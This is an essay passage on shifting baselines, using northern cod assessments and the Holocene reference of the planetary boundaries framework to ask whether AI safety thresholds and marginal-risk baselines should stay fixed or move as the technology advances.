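# Shifting baselines and the Holocene reference state: should AI safety targets stay fixed or move with the technology?

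## What a baseline is and what can move

Shifting baseline syndrome is the habit of taking the conditions one first knew as normal, so that earlier losses go unnoticed. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly introduced the term in a short 1995 essay in *Trends in Ecology & Evolution*. In Pauly's account, roughly, scientists take the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the natural state of the sea and measure later declines from there. The stocks shrink over the next few decades, and the next generation takes the smaller stocks as natural. Each generation can be careful and honest and still report only a moderate decline, because nobody adds the declines together.

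In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about “shifting baselines syndrome”* (2017), Pauly recalled that he wrote the essay for an editor who had a page to fill after another writer failed to deliver. In the same conversation, the environmental writer George Monbiot gave the example of the North Sea, where people congratulate themselves on getting fish stocks almost back to their 1970 baseline. By 1970, mechanised fleets had already been fishing there for over a hundred years.

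A safety target limits how far things may depart from a reference condition, and anyone who sets one must choose that condition. The planetary boundaries framework, a set of limits on human pressure on the Earth, uses the Holocene, roughly the last 11,700 years of stable conditions. For artificial intelligence, the candidates include the world before a given system is released and the world on the day the next one is released.

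### Four terms and one fish stock

Northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador are a convenient example because scientists have tracked them for decades and Canada recently changed how it judges them. Boats caught 810,000 tonnes in 1968. The stock fell by more than 90% in the early 1990s, and the government closed the fishery in 1992.

To tell whether the stock has crossed a limit, officials measure a *control variable*. They use the spawning stock biomass, the total weight of the fish old enough to breed. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) gives the old estimate for 2021 as 411,000 tonnes.

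They also need a *reference state*, the condition from which they measure departures. From 2010 to 2023 this was the cod stock of the 1980s, the last period in which a moderate number of young fish joined the stock each year. The *baseline* is the value of the control variable in the reference state. For the 1980s that was about 790,000 tonnes. *Canada Needs a Reality Check on Northern Cod “Recovery”*, by the Oceana Canada fishery scientist Schijns (2025), gives this figure for the old limit.

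The *limit*, finally, is the largest departure from the baseline that the target allows. The old cod rule allowed none, so any stock smaller than the 1980s average counted as suffering serious harm and fell into what the department calls the critical zone. The 2021 stock was well inside that zone, at 0.52 times the limit (411,000 ÷ 790,000).

A reference state is *fixed* if it is defined by a stated date or version, such as the 1980s, that later events do not change. It is *moving* if people replace it as the world or the technology changes.

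### Four things that can change

In 2024 the department published a new ratio for the same fish in the same year, 1.16 instead of 0.52. To a reader who sees only those two numbers, any of the cases in the table below could explain the change. The first row gives the real starting point, and the other rows are invented cases that all end at 1.16.

| What changed | Stock (thousand tonnes) | Baseline (thousand tonnes) | Smallest stock allowed, as a share of the baseline | Ratio of stock to limit |
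|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 411 | 790 | 100% | 0.52 |
| The world: the cod more than double | 916 | 790 | 100% | 1.16 |
| The estimate of the reference state: the 1980s surveys turn out to have overcounted | 411 | 354 | 100% | 1.16 |
| The reference state: a poorer decade replaces the 1980s | 411 | 354 | 100% | 1.16 |
| The allowed distance: the stock may now fall to 45% of its 1980s average | 411 | 790 | 45% | 1.16 |

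A standard changes only when its reference state or the allowed distance from that state changes. If the cod multiply, the stock now meets the same standard it used to fail. If somebody discovers that the surveys of the 1980s overcounted, the number in the rule changes, but the rule is still "no fewer fish than in the 1980s". Replacing the 1980s with a poorer decade, or letting the stock fall to 45% of its old average, does change the standard. A stock that used to fail now passes, although nobody has learned anything new about the fish of the past or the present.

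A reader cannot tell from the ratio alone which of the four has happened. Even the full row may not be enough, because the rows for the re-estimated 1980s and the replaced 1980s have the same numbers in every column.

The department replaced the 1980s baseline with a calculated one, the stock size that would give the largest catch the fishery could take year after year under average conditions since 1954. This is called BMSY, for biomass at maximum sustainable yield. The department set the limit at 40% of BMSY, and its new model put the 2021 stock at 368,000 tonnes, slightly lower than the earlier estimate. That stock was 1.16 times the limit, so the limit was about 317,000 tonnes and the baseline about 793,000. By coincidence, this is almost exactly the old baseline, so nearly the whole fall in the limit came from allowing the stock to drop to 40% of the baseline.

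(One could carve this up differently. The department scientist who leads the cod assessment, Regular (2025), in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*, explains that the 1980s counted as a time of medium recruitment by comparison with the 1960s. On that description the old rule already had an allowed distance built into it, and more of the change belongs to the reference state. The split depends on how one writes the old rule down. The size of the drop does not.)

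Fisheries and Oceans Canada openly attributed the better status to the lower limit, "not an increase in the quantity of cod". Later documents are harder to follow. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) puts the old limit "roughly 40% higher" than the new one, but by the published ratios it was about 150% higher. Perhaps the intended meaning was that the new limit was 40% *of* the old.

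The limit then kept falling, although the rule did not change again. The ratios in the 2024 assessment imply a limit of about 276,000 tonnes, and those in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) imply about 238,000. The limit fell because its formula uses BMSY, which drops when the model's estimate of natural deaths rises. The department had warned in 2024 that more natural deaths would tend to give the same weight of fish a *better* status.

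It is not obvious which of the four changes this is. The averages cover the whole series, so each new year of data becomes part of the reference state, and the model's estimates for earlier years also change. Regular had anticipated the problem and recommended a limit based on recruitment instead. Across three versions of the model, that limit varied by 48,000 tonnes, compared with about 260,000 tonnes for 40% of BMSY.

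Estimates of the present move too. The 2024 assessment put the 2022 stock at 462,000 tonnes, and the 2026 assessment lowered that estimate to 284,000.

In the summer of 2026, the minister announced that the northern cod stock was in the healthy zone for the first time since the 1992 moratorium (Government of Canada, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026). This comparison across thirty-four years relied on a threshold for "healthy" that the department had set only in September 2025, at 80% of BMSY. Oceans North's *New DFO definitions don’t mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025) pointed out that the new threshold was 270,000 tonnes below the old limit for "critical".

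Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) went further and denied any meaningful increase in the fish themselves. That seems too strong, since the department's July assessment puts the stock at 338,000 tonnes in 2024 and 542,000 in 2026, a rise of 60%. But according to the same assessment, the stock's status has tended to improve by more than the change in biomass supports. At 542,000 tonnes, the stock would be at about 0.69 of the old limit, which is still critical.

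None of this shows that the old limit was correct. Schijns estimates that the spawning stock from 1954 to 1970 was about twice its 2025 level and well above the 1980s average. In the conversation with Monbiot, Pauly called it "completely ludicrous" to rebuild American stocks to their 1980s levels, because foreign fleets had already overfished them by then. Pauly starts his own catch reconstructions in 1950 and admits that any such date is "an arbitrary decision".

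### The same terms in AI

A *safety framework* is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counts thirteen organisations that had published one by October 2025. The leading companies committed to such documents in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, and laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly require them (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

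Frontier AI safety frameworks vary a good deal in content. The research group METR compared twelve and found conditions for halting a model's deployment in nine and for halting its development in eight. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists plans for updating the framework among the usual components, so the people who write these frameworks expect to change them.

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability in a model at which the framework requires stronger protections. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the company's model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human guidance, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a broad goal alone. OpenAI delayed parts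 of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around these safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra two days after the announcement, and its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as the first to reach the Critical level.

The wording of that threshold names no reference state. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold does, as Anterola and colleagues note, because it concerns the harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", only implies one through the word "existing". It covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks" to cyberattacks, and which bottlenecks exist depends on the year someone reads it.

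*Marginal risk* is the risk that a system adds compared with a stated baseline, as opposed to the total risk. Williams and colleagues list several possible baselines:

- how well people do the same task;
- the world at an earlier date, for example with the models of 2023;
- the company's own previous model;
- a competitor's model.

Companies reasonably like the measure because the difference in risk between two situations is easier to estimate than the total risk. Catastrophes are rare, so nobody has good data on the total.

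Anterola and colleagues calculate marginal risk by subtraction. For each route to harm, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm of one success. They do this with and without the AI system, take the difference, and add up the differences over all the routes. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, the baseline harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 3%, harm rises to $30 million, and the marginal risk is $10 million a year.

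A marginal risk estimate depends on which baseline one subtracts. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that already includes the riskiest models available. The estimate also depends on how well we know the baseline. For cybercrime without AI, Anterola and colleagues adopt an estimate of $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Somebody will surely revise that figure, but the new one will be a better estimate of the same reference state, just as a recount of 1980s cod would be.

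*Human oversight* is people's ability to notice, understand, stop and correct what an AI system does. Oversight of Astra relies partly on software classifiers, which check the model's reasoning and actions and stop a task when they detect possible unauthorised activity. Someone using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may then have to review the action before the task continues, but if a program is calling the model directly, the task ends.

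The control variable for an oversight target could be the share of unauthorised actions that a person catches, or the time until a person stops one. Finding the baseline is harder. The reference state could be a supervisor who reads every step before it happens, or one who sees far less because they see only what the classifiers flag.

### Fixed or moving

Regular asked whether the reference points for cod should be "static or dynamic", which is nearly the same question as whether the reference for an AI safety target should stay fixed or move with the technology.

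A fixed reference can become outdated as conditions change. Jake Rice, a former chief scientist at the Canadian fisheries department, told Sustainable Fisheries UW, a website on fisheries science, that by the 2010s changes in the ocean had made the cod stock much less productive even without fishing. He said the old rebuilding target was out of reach and managers knew it. If Rice is right, comparing the stock with the 1980s limit no longer measured the effect of fishing, and coastal towns were giving up a modest catch to rebuild the stock to a size the ocean could no longer support. Schijns disagrees and thinks a real recovery is possible if Canada also rebuilds capelin, the small fish that cod eat.

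Tests of AI models can become outdated in the same way. The developers of safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) accepted that their tests lose validity as the conditions of use change and as people change what they mean by "safety". Only one of them reported updating the benchmark regularly.

The danger of a moving reference is that nobody notices a loss. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) borrows from a study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster the idea that a practice that breaks a safety norm comes to seem normal once people have repeated it often enough without an accident. The paper argues that in a young industry with no mature standard, current practice becomes the baseline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that several developers measure their risk against that of their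 competitors, and warns that this could weaken standards across the field. Standards could fall without any developer deciding to lower them, because each would be comparing itself with the others as they are now and finding little difference.

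## How the planetary boundaries derive limits from the Holocene

The planetary boundaries framework compares each year's Earth with the Earth before industry, so a slow decline cannot pass for normal, as it can in fisheries science. Johan Rockström and colleagues introduced the framework in *Nature* in 2009. They named nine processes that keep the planet stable, and people had already crossed the limits for three of them, according to *A safe operating space for humanity*, the Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary of the paper. Will Steffen and colleagues revised the limits in 2015, and Richardson, Steffen and colleagues (2023) revised them again in *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries*. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) has published a yearly check-up since 2024. PIK's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026) reports that people have crossed seven limits, each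 by its largest margin so far.

### From a process to a limit

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a process that regulates the state of the whole Earth.
2. Choose a control variable for it.
3. Estimate the value of that variable in the Holocene.
4. Find the range in which dangerous change becomes likely.
5. Put the limit at the cautious end of that range.

The nine processes are climate change, the decline of living things and of what they do for the planet (*biosphere integrity*), land use, fresh water, nitrogen and phosphorus flows, ocean acidification, airborne particles, the thinning of the ozone layer, and *novel entities* (plastics, synthetic chemicals and other things that would not exist without people).

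Each process has only one or two control variables, so a single number often has to represent many kinds of change. For land use, Richardson and colleagues use the remaining forest area, because forests influenced the Holocene climate more than any other type of land ecosystem. This variable doesn't measure the loss of other ecosystems, such as when a marsh is drained or a prairie is ploughed.

The planetary boundaries also don't share a single Holocene baseline. *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them* (Thompson, 2026) describes the baseline as roughly the mid-19th century. For plant growth, Richardson and colleagues use the average over the whole pre-industrial Holocene. For extinctions, they use the average of the last ten million years, a period that extends far beyond the Holocene. Where conditions were stable, the choice of century matters little. The choice of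 year would matter more for a fixed AI reference, because models change so much from one year to the next.

For the last two steps, Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues (2025), in *Planetary Health Check 2025*, list six kinds of evidence:

- assessments by international scientific panels;
- departures from the Holocene range;
- studies of how well ecosystems recover from shocks;
- computer simulations of the Earth;
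- feedbacks that experts have identified, such as the one between forest loss and the carbon cycle;
- possible tipping points, where a small change can set off a large and often irreversible shift.

Only one of the six is about the Holocene range. The Holocene is the baseline for measuring change, but most of the evidence on how much change is too much comes from other sources.

That evidence does not show where a sudden shift would occur. Richardson and colleagues write that the limits do not predict one, and that science still lacks a theory of when a rising risk becomes very high. In an interview that Thompson quotes, Katherine Richardson compared the limits to blood pressure, where a high reading does not guarantee a heart attack but makes one more likely.

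### Carbon dioxide, step by step

The baseline for carbon dioxide is its preindustrial concentration in the air, about 280 parts per million (ppm). Richardson and colleagues put the zone of increasing risk between 350 and 450 ppm, which corresponds to roughly 1°C to 2°C of warming if other influences on the climate follow mainstream scenarios. They set the limit at the bottom of that zone, 350 ppm, which allows a rise of about 70 ppm above the baseline.

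Carbon dioxide has reached a record 426 ppm in the 2026 check-up, Thompson reports. That is 146 ppm above the Holocene baseline of 280 ppm, a little more than twice the rise that the 350 ppm limit allows. The concentration is also 76 ppm above the limit, and the high-risk line is 100 ppm above it, at 450 ppm. The 2025 edition gave 423 ppm, so at the same pace the concentration would reach 450 ppm in about eight years.

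The atmosphere passed 350 ppm in 1987. If the reference state had been the air of that year, with the same 70 ppm allowed on top, the limit would be 420 ppm, and people would have crossed it only in the last few years. The atmosphere would be the same, but the warning would have come more than three decades later.

The limit of 350 ppm needs more explanation than the baseline of 280 ppm, because Holocene carbon dioxide never came near 350. The limit deliberately allows conditions that the Holocene did not have, on the grounds that the Earth can absorb some disturbance. The evidence cited is modelling and the climates of earlier warm periods between ice ages, which suggest that the planet would probably stay in a Holocene-like state if people respected all nine limits. Sakschewski and colleagues report that land and ocean have taken up more than half of human greenhouse gas emissions over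 the past 150 years, but that this capacity is weakening. If so, there is a case for lowering the limit while keeping the baseline at 280 ppm.

The limit also depends directly on how cautious one chooses to be. The Paris Agreement's target of 1.5°C falls inside the zone of increasing risk, so governments that adopted it accepted more danger than the framework does. One could agree with Richardson and colleagues about every measurement and still prefer a carbon dioxide limit of 400 parts per million.

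Not all the limits leave this kind of room. In November 2026 Su, Rockström and colleagues proposed limits for the frozen parts of the Earth and set them at the edge of the Holocene range. Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries* (2026), an interactive guide made with PIK's support, gives the details. Sea ice now covers 16.5 million square kilometres, below the minimum of 19.8 million. Land ice, at 27.63 million gigatonnes, is still above its minimum of 27.48 million, but at least 0.64 million gigatonnes will melt whatever people do now. Su and colleagues include that future loss, so they count the land ice limit as already crossed. For sea ice and snow, their Holocene baseline is a 700-year run of a climate model set about 6,000 years ago.

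Climate change has a second control variable, *radiative forcing*, the extra energy that human activity traps, measured in watts per square metre. Its limit is 1 and its high-risk line is 1.5. Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026) gives a current value of 3.1, about twice the high-risk line. The climate is still in the zone of increasing risk if judged by carbon dioxide alone. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that PIK places climate change in the high-risk zone, apparently because PIK uses whichever variable shows the greater risk.

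### Why the Holocene?

None of these measurements shows that anyone should *want* to stay near the Holocene. The argument for that runs roughly as follows:

- Large settled societies have existed only in the Holocene.
- The Holocene was stable.
- Pushing the Earth out of it risks abrupt and irreversible change.
- People ought to avoid that risk, even at some cost.
- Where the evidence gives only a range, the limit belongs at its cautious end.

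The claim that the Holocene was stable is empirical and well supported. Richardson and colleagues report that the Earth's average surface temperature varied by only about half a degree either way from roughly 9,000 years ago until the Industrial Revolution. Plants on land produced about 55.9 billion tonnes of carbon a year, give or take 1.1 billion. Rainfall was also steady, particularly from the middle of the Holocene onward.

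That settled societies have existed only in the Holocene is also a finding, but it is a sample of one. Nobody has seen farming and cities arise in a much warmer world, and nobody has seen them fail to. So the record is a good reason to be careful about leaving known conditions, and a poor reason to think that every other state would be worse. Nor does the record prove that stability *caused* the farming and the cities. (Critics of the framework press a related point, that people prospered by changing Holocene conditions.)

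The scientific claim that leaving the Holocene is dangerous concerns the future and is less certain. Rockström and colleagues warned in 2009 of "irreversible and abrupt environmental change", a phrase that *Analysis of the Scale of Global Human Needs and Opportunities* quotes. The geological record lends some support to the warning, since the Earth has been largely ice-free in past warm periods, with quite different plants and animals. But the record does not show how much disturbance would set off such a change today.

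The last two premises are value judgements. Richardson and colleagues treat the duty to avoid the risk as close to self-evident ("It is clearly in humanity's interest"), and few people would disagree about the extreme cases. But the limits sit well short of those, and reasonable people differ on how much present benefit to give up for a smaller chance of disaster. Climate data cannot settle that question. Rockström and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that choosing a safe distance involves a normative judgement about how societies deal with risk and uncertainty, and that they had chosen to be risk-averse.

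The argument does not demand a return to the Holocene. Its limit for carbon dioxide is 350 ppm, whereas a return would mean 280 ppm. *Our future in the Anthropocene biosphere* goes further and expresses the hope of stabilising the Earth in a state *warmer* than the Holocene, with people dominating the living world. It still uses the boundaries to describe how far conditions have moved from the Holocene, which is consistent because a baseline for measuring change does not have to be the goal.

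### A baseline that grows with the pollution

For one boundary, Richardson and colleagues wanted a limit on how much of the world's plant growth people take for themselves, either by harvesting it or by preventing it, for instance by replacing a forest with a less productive field. In 2020 people took the equivalent of 16.8 billion tonnes of carbon. The researchers had to choose openly whether to divide this amount by a fixed reference or a moving one.

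Plants grow faster in air with more carbon dioxide. Without human land use, growth in 2020 would have been 71.4 billion tonnes, compared with the Holocene average of 55.9 billion. The human share, 16.8 billion tonnes, is 30% of Holocene growth, or 23.5% of the growth possible in 2020.

Richardson and colleagues chose the Holocene figure. The extra growth removes carbon from the air and slows the warming, so they argue that people should protect it and not treat it as a larger harvest. They set the limit at 10% of the Holocene average, which allows people 5.6 billion tonnes. A limit of 10% of today's potential would allow 7.1 billion, and the allowance would go on rising for as long as carbon dioxide made plants grow faster. Polluters would earn a bigger harvest by polluting. (Something similar happens in AI when a company measures the risk its model adds to a world that already contains the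 riskiest models.)

One argument for a moving baseline is that subtracting the human share from today's potential plant growth leaves 54.6 billion tonnes for all other life, almost as much as all land plants produced in the Holocene. That might reassure someone who cared only about the quantity of food left for wild animals. Richardson and colleagues would answer that major indicators of the state of the living world have fallen sharply in recent decades, and that the extra growth helps limit warming. The choice of baseline thus depends on this last, causal claim. If it were false, the case for the moving baseline would be much stronger.

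The human share is now above the 20% high-risk line whichever measure is used. By the Holocene measure, people crossed the 10% limit in the late 19th century. The authors do not conclude that people should eat less than they did then. They expect future societies to rely increasingly on plant growth above the Holocene level, excluding the growth that stores carbon.

### What changed while the Holocene stayed put

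A fixed reference state has not meant fixed limits. The table shows four revisions since 2009.

| Process | Earlier rule | Later rule | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | At most 35 million tonnes a year (2009) | At most 62 million tonnes a year (2015) | The allowed distance |
| Land use | At most 15% of ice-free land under crops (2009) | At least 75% of the original forest still standing (2015) | The control variable |
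| Fresh water | At most 4,000 cubic kilometres consumed a year (2009) | A cap on the share of land with disturbed rivers or soil moisture (2023) | The control variable |
| What living things do for the planet | An index of how abundant wild species still are (2015) | At most 10% of Holocene plant growth taken by people (2023) | The control variable |

The nitrogen limit covers the nitrogen that people deliberately take from the air, mainly to make fertiliser. In 2009 Rockström and colleagues set it at about a quarter of the flow at the time and called it a first guess. This was odd for the framework, because the limit was a fraction of the present flow and not a distance from the Holocene. In 2015 Steffen and colleagues replaced it with a figure from de Vries and colleagues (2013), who had worked out how much nitrogen people could add before the runoff did too much damage to lakes and rivers.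 The new limit was better founded and more than 75% higher. The current flow of 165 million tonnes a year is still 2.7 times the new limit, and 4.7 times the old one.

In the other three rows, the control variable itself changed, which the northern cod example did not illustrate. The old and new ratios have no common unit, so the shift in the standard cannot be expressed as a percentage. To learn whether the standard became stricter, one would have to judge the same year by both rules.

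There can still be good reasons to switch variables. Richardson and colleagues dropped the index of wild species because it depends on expert opinion that is not readily available for many regions, including the oceans, and because nobody understands well how it relates to how the planet works. The new variable for fresh water covers rivers that run too high as well as too low, while a total for water use misses the high flows.

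The reported figures can jump between editions even when the rule for setting the limits stays the same. The 2024 Planetary Health Check used freshwater data from 1995–2005, and the 2025 edition used data from 2010–2019. According to Sakschewski and colleagues, 22.6% of land now has unusual river flow, against a limit of 12.9%, and 22% has unusual soil moisture, against a limit of 12.4%. Comparing the two editions would make more than a decade of change look as if it had happened in one year.

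Globaïa warns that each edition uses its own definitions, so a reading can move "because the science moved rather than because the planet did". In the 2025 edition, 59% of the original forest remained and people took 30% of Holocene plant growth. Globaïa's *A Living Planet* gives 64% and 21% for 2026. Neither quantity really changed that much in a year, so presumably the data or the method changed. PIK's statement that all seven excesses are the largest so far can be true only if somebody has recalculated the earlier years in the same way.

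The count of crossed limits has the same weakness. It rose from three in 2009 to seven today, partly because conditions worsened and partly because some parts of the framework had no proposed limit until 2023 and so could not be counted before then.

### Did the ocean cross its limit, or did the limit cross the ocean?

In 2025, ocean acidification became the seventh limit to be crossed. The control variable is the *saturation state* of aragonite, the mineral from which corals and many shellfish build their skeletons and shells. Aragonite forms more easily when its saturation state is higher. As seawater absorbs carbon dioxide, it becomes more acidic and the saturation state falls. The limit is 80% of the pre-industrial value.

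The limit for ocean acidification is 80% of the pre-industrial aragonite saturation state. For years scientists put the pre-industrial value at 3.44, which gives a limit of 2.75. In 2025, Sakschewski and colleagues updated that estimate and raised the limit to 2.86, which implies a baseline of about 3.58. They put the current value at 2.84.

| | With the older baseline | With the 2025 baseline |
|---|---|---|
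| Pre-industrial value | 3.44 | about 3.58 |
| Limit (80%) | 2.75 | 2.86 |
| Current value | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| Current value as a share of the baseline | 83% | 79% |
| Result | within the limit | limit crossed |

So the revised baseline decided the result, since the same water would have been within the old limit. DataHub's *Planetary Boundaries*, a data page that still uses the old limit of 2.75, lists the ocean at about 2.84 and counts it as within the limit.

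Sakschewski and colleagues attributed the higher limit to "a better understanding of the preindustrial state" and presented the crossing as a new assessment that followed updates to data and methods. The reference state and the 80% rule stayed the same. The revision updated the estimate of that reference state, as a recount of the 1980s cod would.

The crossing should be taken seriously even though the baseline estimate changed. If the new estimate is better than the old one, the old limit was always too lenient, and the ocean probably fell below 80% of its pre-industrial value some time before anyone noticed. Keeping 2.75 for consistency would have meant defending a number that was no longer justified. A fixed reference state requires this sort of revision, because the commitment was to stay at or above 80% of the real pre-industrial value, whatever that turned out to be.

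The margin is thin, though. If the true baseline were 3.55 instead of 3.58, less than 1% lower, the current value would sit exactly on the limit. The 2026 reading in *A Living Planet* is 2.85, which halves the gap to the limit. If the two editions were comparable, the ocean would be slightly *less* acidic than the year before, yet PIK says the pressure is still increasing. The long decline is far better established than whether the ocean has crossed the limit.

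The 2025 edition also made 2.75, the old safe limit, the new high-risk line. It is only 0.11 from the new safe limit.

The ocean did keep acidifying in 2025, but acidification became the seventh crossed limit that year because scientists had corrected their estimate of preindustrial conditions. A year later, the short versions left out this explanation. PIK's press release for the 2026 edition gives 2025 as the year in which the limit was crossed, and Thompson writes that "we breached a seventh" last year. Both read as if a change in the ocean had pushed it past the limit that year.

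## The objection that people changed the Holocene environment on purpose

Critics of the planetary boundaries argue that people benefited from changing Holocene conditions, so it makes little sense to measure safety from them. This objection combines claims about history, welfare and ethics, and a person can accept some of them without accepting the others. For example, someone can agree that people reshaped the land long before industry and still want to keep the climate of that time, or agree that fertiliser feeds billions of people and still think the world uses too much of it.

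### People were already there

Ellis, Gauthier and colleagues (2021) report in *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years* that people already lived on 72.5% of the Earth's land in 10,000 BCE. The figure comes from HYDE 3.2, a computer reconstruction of past populations and land use. Ellis and colleagues divided the land outside Antarctica into about 1.4 million hexagons of about 96 square kilometres each, and sorted each one into one of three types at sixty dates.

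| Type of land | Definition | Share in 10,000 BCE | Share in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlands | No people, crops, pasture or towns | 27.5% | 19% |
| Cultured | People present; crops, pasture and towns cover less than 20% | 72.5% | 30% |
| Intensive | Crops, pasture and towns cover 20% or more | almost none | 51% |

Wild land shrank by only 8.5 percentage points over 12,000 years, while intensively used land grew to half of all land. So most fields, pastures and cities replaced land that people already hunted, gathered or farmed lightly on. Ellis and colleagues blame today's loss of species mainly on this intensification and on the colonisers who took over land that other societies had looked after.

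The argument is weakest where it moves from "inhabited" to "shaped". The map shows where people lived but doesn't measure what they did there, and a hexagon counts as shaped even with far less than one person per square kilometre. To connect the two, Ellis and colleagues rely on separate archaeological evidence that by then every society burned vegetation, hunted or spread useful plants. That seems reasonable, but "shaped" then covers anything from an occasional fire to a cleared valley.

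The number also depends heavily on the model. An earlier version of the same database had 82% of the land still wild in 6,000 BCE, four thousand years later. The newer version differs because it spreads thin populations much more widely. It probably still underestimates how much land was inhabited, since it leaves nearly half of North America empty in 10,000 BCE, which contradicts much of the archaeological evidence.

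Some early changes were certainly deliberate. *The sleeping crops of eastern North America* defines a domesticated landscape as one where people have altered ecosystems to make food more abundant, accessible or predictable. *Archaeological and Contemporary Evidence Indicates Low Sea Otter Prevalence* proposes that people on the Pacific coast may have deliberately kept sea otters away from the shellfish beds near their villages. It is less clear how much of this had lasting effects. According to *Legacy effects of selective coppicing on forest regeneration in Bronze Age Italy*, some scholars date irreversible change from the first farmers and others only from recent economic growth.

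Defenders of the framework can accept nearly all of this. Their case for the Holocene concerns global quantities such as temperature, which stayed within about half a degree while people burned, hunted and planted. If anything, the history shows that the planet can absorb a good deal of local change without leaving its Holocene state.

A more awkward version of the objection draws on the climatologist William Ruddiman's argument that early farmers released enough carbon dioxide and methane to hold off a natural cooling. If Ruddiman is right, people helped cause the stable climate. It would still be worth keeping, but nobody could defend it as the climate that would have existed without people.

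The objection is stronger against the limit on land use, which measures how much of the original forest remains. "Original" means the forest that would grow if nobody had cleared any, but people already lived in more than 95% of temperate woodland in 10,000 BCE. This reference state is therefore partly imaginary. The practical error may be small, because scattered hunters leave most trees standing. Better archaeology could also correct it.

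### Farms and fertiliser

The claim about welfare is harder to answer. *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis* (Nordhaus, Shellenberger and Blomqvist, 2012), a report for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank in California, makes it most fully. Food production rose enormously in the 20th century because farmers used synthetic fertiliser and irrigation. Before that, it rose because they turned forest into fields. All of these changes moved the environment away from its Holocene state. The nitrogen limit proposed in 2009 would have cut the amount of nitrogen people take from the air by more than 70%.

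Nordhaus and colleagues conclude that people owe the development of the past two hundred years to the conditions of the *Anthropocene*, the period in which humans dominate the Earth. They also point to what other researchers call the environmentalist's paradox. For decades, most of the services that ecosystems provide, such as cleaning the air and holding back disease, have declined, and human welfare has improved all the same. (Food is an ecosystem service too, and it went up.)

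Nordhaus and colleagues also object to adding everything up into one global number. In some regions fertiliser pollutes groundwater and kills marine life in coastal waters, while in many parts of Africa more of it would do great good. Using less in Africa would not clean up a river in China. Ruth DeFries and colleagues made a related proposal, "planetary opportunities", in 2012. Nordhaus and colleagues describe it as a proposal that scientists set out the trade-offs between possible actions and let the public decide.

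Nordhaus and colleagues make an exception for the climate, where they see "very good reasons" to prefer Holocene conditions. Their objection applies to the six processes for which nobody has found a global threshold: land use, loss of species, nitrogen, fresh water, airborne particles and chemical pollution.

Rockström (2012) replied to this and other criticism in *Addressing some key misconceptions*, calling the Holocene "the only state that we know for certain can support the modern world". Taken literally, that is wrong, because the modern world has never had Holocene levels of nitrogen, farmland or carbon dioxide. About five billion people were alive when atmospheric carbon dioxide passed 350 ppm in 1987, and more than eight billion are alive now.

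A weaker version of the reply is much easier to defend. People made their gains while the climate was still close to its Holocene state, so the gains do not show that people could do without that state. A farmer who doubles the harvest with fertiliser still doesn't know how the crop would do without reliable rain. Some of the harm also arrives late. Ice sheets take centuries to respond fully to warmer air, so prosperity at 426 ppm of carbon dioxide today is poor evidence that this level is safe.

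This answer defends the Holocene baseline for climate, which Nordhaus and colleagues had already conceded. Their argument still holds for nitrogen and farmland, at least against anyone who treats the Holocene value as the target, but it doesn't show that present levels are right. Nordhaus and colleagues themselves describe the damage from excess nitrogen as substantial, and fertiliser that washes off a field doesn't help grow food.

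### Room for one more field

Defenders also say that the limits protect global conditions and leave local decisions alone. In Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2017), Rockström, Richardson and Steffen describe the framework as a complement to local management of ecosystems, not a replacement for it. For example, it does not prohibit a particular farmer from clearing a particular field.

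But local changes add up. According to the same reply, respecting the limits on land and living things would require "zero or close to zero" further growth of farmland, which would leave about half of all land as natural ecosystems. Each new field would then have to replace an old one. Less than 75% of the original forest is left and the limit on land has already been crossed, so a country may still clear land only if others restore more than it clears.

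Biermann and Kim (2020), in *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework*, a review of a decade of debate, point out that a rule about remaining forest places the greatest burden on countries that still have forests. Many European countries cleared theirs centuries ago and grew rich from farming the land. Europe has moved furthest from the Holocene baseline, yet the rule would burden it less than the countries that have stayed closest to that baseline.

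This seems to me the most serious form of the practical objection, and the distinction between global and local does not answer it. A reference state measures how far the world has moved, but it provides no rule for sharing out the movement that remains. Without such a rule, a global limit tends in practice to favour those who moved first. Steffen and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that their framework leaves out equity and that how societies develop is a political decision. That is a reasonable division of labour, but somebody still has to decide how to share the remaining movement fairly.

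### The fence and the cliff

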